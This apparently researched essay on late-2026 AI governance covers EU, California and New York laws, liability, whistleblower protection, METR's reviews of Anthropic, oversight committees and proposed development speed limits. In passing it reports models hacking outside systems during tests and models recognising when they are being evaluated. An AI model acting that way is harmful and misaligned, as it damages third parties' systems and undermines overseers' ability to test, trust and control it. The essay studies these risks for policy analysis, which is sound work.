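The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model can pose such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

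Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, a company largely decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model stays within it. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to banning the release of a dangerous model.

California's SB 53 works mainly by holding companies to their own safety commitments. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so skipping a test that its framework requires would break the law. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, which has no such ban.

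| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties of the largest developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
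| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

A company can rewrite its own framework, which weakens a law that enforces it. In February 2026, the month after SB 53's duties began, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. If courts can enforce a promise, a company's lawyers also have a reason to make it vaguer.

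The fines are small beside the value of an early launch. The maximum EU fine, three per cent of a year's sales, equals about 11 days of sales. For a company that thought it had a one-in-five chance of paying that fine, the expected cost would be about two days of sales. California's $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year. Losing access to European customers for several months would cost far more than any of these fines, so the Commission's power to restrict a model probably matters most.

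The laws also differ in how they treat what companies do before release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable whether the law covers incidents like the break-ins during hacking tests. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Summaries at that interval are frequent enough to reveal a pattern but too slow to stop a particular model.

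Federal rules in the United States are weaker. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to WBOC. The review is voluntary, so a company that wants to release quickly can decline it. A full month would give government testers ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, Newsday reports.

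### Protection for people who report dangers

The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter warned that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity. SB 53 partly fills this gap by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the conduct behind it is legal. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a dismissed employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

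Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, update them monthly and inform directors at least quarterly. Directors could then learn of concerns that managers might otherwise drop, but a quarterly briefing may come after the launch.

The law's main gap is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so a product engineer who notices a fault may have no protection unless the company is also breaking a law. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not sharing confidential information with an outside evaluator such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

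The EU's general protection for whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove the protection. Even under a strong law, an engineer who spoke up would still face a long court case and perhaps a reputation as a troublemaker. Such a law makes speaking up less risky, but does not change who makes the decision about a launch.

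### Making companies pay for harm

Liability gives a company a reason to care about damage to outsiders, which its share price would otherwise only partly reflect. In the United States, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues point to a 1932 case about a tugboat that carried no working radio receiver. Most tugboats carried none, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. An AI company that tests for only a week therefore could not count on the defence that its rivals do the same.

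Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost a company $100 million and lower the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent $200 million in accident losses on average, so a court that reasoned as in the tugboat case would probably expect the company to do it. A company that expected to pay for the accident would test without waiting for a court.

This incentive fails for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would cost $5 trillion, the company is worth $1 trillion, and a $20 billion precaution would reduce the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The precaution saves society $50 billion on average but saves the company only $10 billion, so a company that considered only its own money would not take it. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm, and a disaster could be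 too large for any court award to compensate.

Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from the nuclear industry. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators, and they argue that a similar cap could reward AI companies that accept certification and document their safety decisions. A cap might attract companies, but it would also reduce what they stand to lose. Documentation can also become a formality. Before the Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear regulation had encouraged people to follow formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge.

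The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. A separate directive treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects even without proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. In the United States, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives aren't aligned.

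### What an outside review can establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show the extent and limits of what outsiders with real access can learn. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In a review published on October 20, METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

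A conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability needs to be checked again for every stronger model, and Anthropic released one 20 days later. In its review, METR saw examples that were left out of the public version of Anthropic's report, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In a second assessment, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but attributed this to its overall rate of progress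 and what it expected from future models. METR's work may have contributed to that conclusion, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Evaluators who visit a company for a few weeks see it only briefly, and often when it is ready for them. In September, Anthropic promised to give some outside evaluators permanent access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they will have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei wrote in November that the work had begun. He compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator present during training could have noticed that Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, which a test of the finished model would be unlikely to reveal.

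Unlike a bank supervisor, an embedded evaluator has no legal authority. They can publish a warning but can't delay a launch, and the company can end the arrangement. The redactions in November suggest that evaluators aren't free to publish everything they see. Sharing an office and a canteen with the staff they are checking may also make them less willing to embarrass those staff.

### Who can stop a launch

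OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first the committee, whose members included Altman, only made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and said the committee could delay a release. Altman was no longer a member. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

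Paul Christiano joined this committee in September 2026. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. His appointment gives the committee a well-known critic. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

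There seems to be no public case of the committee blocking a launch that management wanted. Managers may withdraw doubtful models before the committee has to block them, or the committee may seldom object. It depends on what people tell it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The foundation also holds a large stake in the company, so it gains from successful launches like any other shareholder.

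Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, which gives it less direct control. Choosing directors influences a company over years, while a launch decision can take days. The trustees have a more immediate say only in particular cases, such as approving a risk report that relies on marginal risk.

Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the remaining power. According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, a single share that they hold through a separate company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. This protects Anthropic from investors who might demand faster releases, but it also means outside shareholders can't stop the founders if they become less cautious.

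### Why a shared limit can succeed where one promise fails

Suppose company A is 30 days ahead of company B, and waiting 60 days would make either company's next model much safer. If A waits alone, it falls 30 days behind. If both have to wait, A is still 30 days ahead and both models are safer. In the race model, one careful company often has little effect because its rivals keep cutting corners to beat it. A limit on all of them removes the advantage of cutting corners.

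In June, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026).

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Nolan reports that these agreements would start with measures that benefit all sides, such as outlawing the use of AI to make biological weapons. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless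 gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong.

In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a more specific limit. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would be legally barred from using it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

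In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if people will lose control of AI after six more generations of models, six 14-day waits would postpone this by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

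Both figures are too high, because researchers would keep working with the older model during each wait. If they worked at 60% of the speed the new model would allow, a 60-day wait would delay their progress by only 24 days, and six waits would delay it by 144. Companies could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none large enough for the new model to count as "significantly" more capable.

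Häggström's deeper objection is that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. Supporters of this position call it "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Anthropic's view that stopping alone would not start a wider discussion is a guess. A leading company that shut down its training and explained why would attract enormous attention, and governments might act. But it could try this only once, and if governments did nothing, it would have lost most of its influence.

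Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay to the next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a listed company can't afford to slow down at all.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours limits based more on evidence of safety than on a fixed period. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants the industry to have "shared safety bars" and the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them. According to Mills, Altman strongly supported Pachocki's November proposal for industry-wide limits in public.

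A fixed waiting period is easier to check than a safety standard, but it may be too long for a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one. A safety standard would better match the delay to the danger, if companies can agree on a test. In his essay, Pachocki expects it to become less and less possible to monitor models by reading their reasoning, which could make a test hard to agree on. Making each company's existing framework mandatory would not create a common standard, because the strictest company would still be bound by stricter rules than its rivals.

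### Two pledges

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to establish:

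- internal controls on models' abilities and alignment, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The second and fourth layers could help concerns reach the board without going through the launch team. But the accord creates no legal duties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

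Courts may give the accord some force. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already influence what American judges consider reasonable care. If a model caused a disaster and its developer had promised to hire an outside auditor but never did, the victims' lawyers would cite the broken promise as evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The alerts could be useful because one company's accident may reveal a fault in another's models. But each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which signed the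 White House accord, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States or China.

Under either pledge, companies A and B each still gain by launching first, and neither can be sure that the other will wait.

### Checking, competition law and outsiders

A shared limit needs inspectors because either side could gain by secretly breaking it. Suppose A and B agree to wait 60 days, but B waits only 14. B gains 46 days, enough to turn a 30-day deficit into a 16-day lead. Now suppose that if inspectors catch B, it loses those 46 days and must also wait through a penalty period. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a penalty of more than 46 days makes cheating a net loss on average. If they catch one in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 414 days.

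Embedded evaluators could probably enforce a waiting period reasonably well, since companies keep records of which models their staff and agents use. They would have more trouble checking whether a company had tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability. Inspectors checking on another country might have only indirect evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use, which can't show what the chips are doing.

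Competition law could also prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow a release. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output or delay products, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. Judges have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, because companies could also use them to delay expensive safeguards. In 1969 the government sued the main American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

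In his September essay, Amodei accepts that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies can safely share many kinds of safety research, and they can ask for legislation together, as their employees did in the July petition. A law that imposed the limit would avoid the legal problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a private deal.

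Developers outside the agreement would limit how long it could last. If the nearest outsider is eight months behind and doesn't slow down, the members can delay by about eight months in total before it catches up. They might have somewhat longer if the outsider has been learning from their models, because a delay would leave it less to copy. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China, where models with downloadable weights are closing the gap. Nobody can recall those models once they are released, so a limit imposed after an outsider had released a dangerous one would achieve much less.

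Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking agreements with China. He also welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. Governments that exchange accurate reports of accidents may find it easier to agree on inspections later, though the hotline itself doesn't limit anything.

### The case against slowing down

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a year's delay would postpone treatments that save a million lives a year. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Anyone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate that the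 chance is more than 10% would consider that reduction easy to achieve, but someone who thinks the risk may be zero could reasonably reject a delay that would lead to a million deaths.

The strength of this objection depends on what the rule delays. Amodei's waiting period would stop a company from using a new model to improve future models, but doctors and biologists could use the new model straight away. Holding a model back from everyone would do much more harm. The economic objection also applies mainly to broad delays. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could make many people poorer. A narrow limit would still let companies sell what they have already built.

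Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for limits. Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) argues that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat" around the companies already there. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists similar reactions to the July petition, including the complaint that the industry was asking the US government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

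The race explains why companies might sincerely want a rule while declining to act alone. But a company that sincerely wants a rule can still gain an advantage from it. In the example of A and B, the shared wait preserves A's lead, which is why A might support it. Rules can spare smaller developers, as California's revenue threshold does, but this doesn't help a company in second place. Karpf sees regulation as the way to change what the market rewards, but he objects to letting the industry write its own rules. The best way to meet his objection is to have officials who own no shares in any of the companies decide on the limits.

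It is harder to answer the worry that a slowdown could let a less careful rival take the lead, increasing the danger it was meant to reduce. Mowshowitz replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a good argument only if the delay is known to be shorter than the US lead. If its length is uncertain, a government could review the limit every few months against the progress of developers it doesn't cover.

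Finally, the measures that would trigger a limit are unreliable. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count but is a poor guide to what a model will do. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and METR doubted that its own methods would detect a higher risk at Anthropic. A limit based on such evidence could hold back a harmless model for months or let a dangerous one through. But a company that decides to launch relies on the same evidence. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, it matters a great deal whether the company must show that it is safe before release or somebody else must show that it is dangerous. Neither California's law nor New York's requires the company to show that its model is safe before release. The EU's code comes closer, but lets the company choose the standard.
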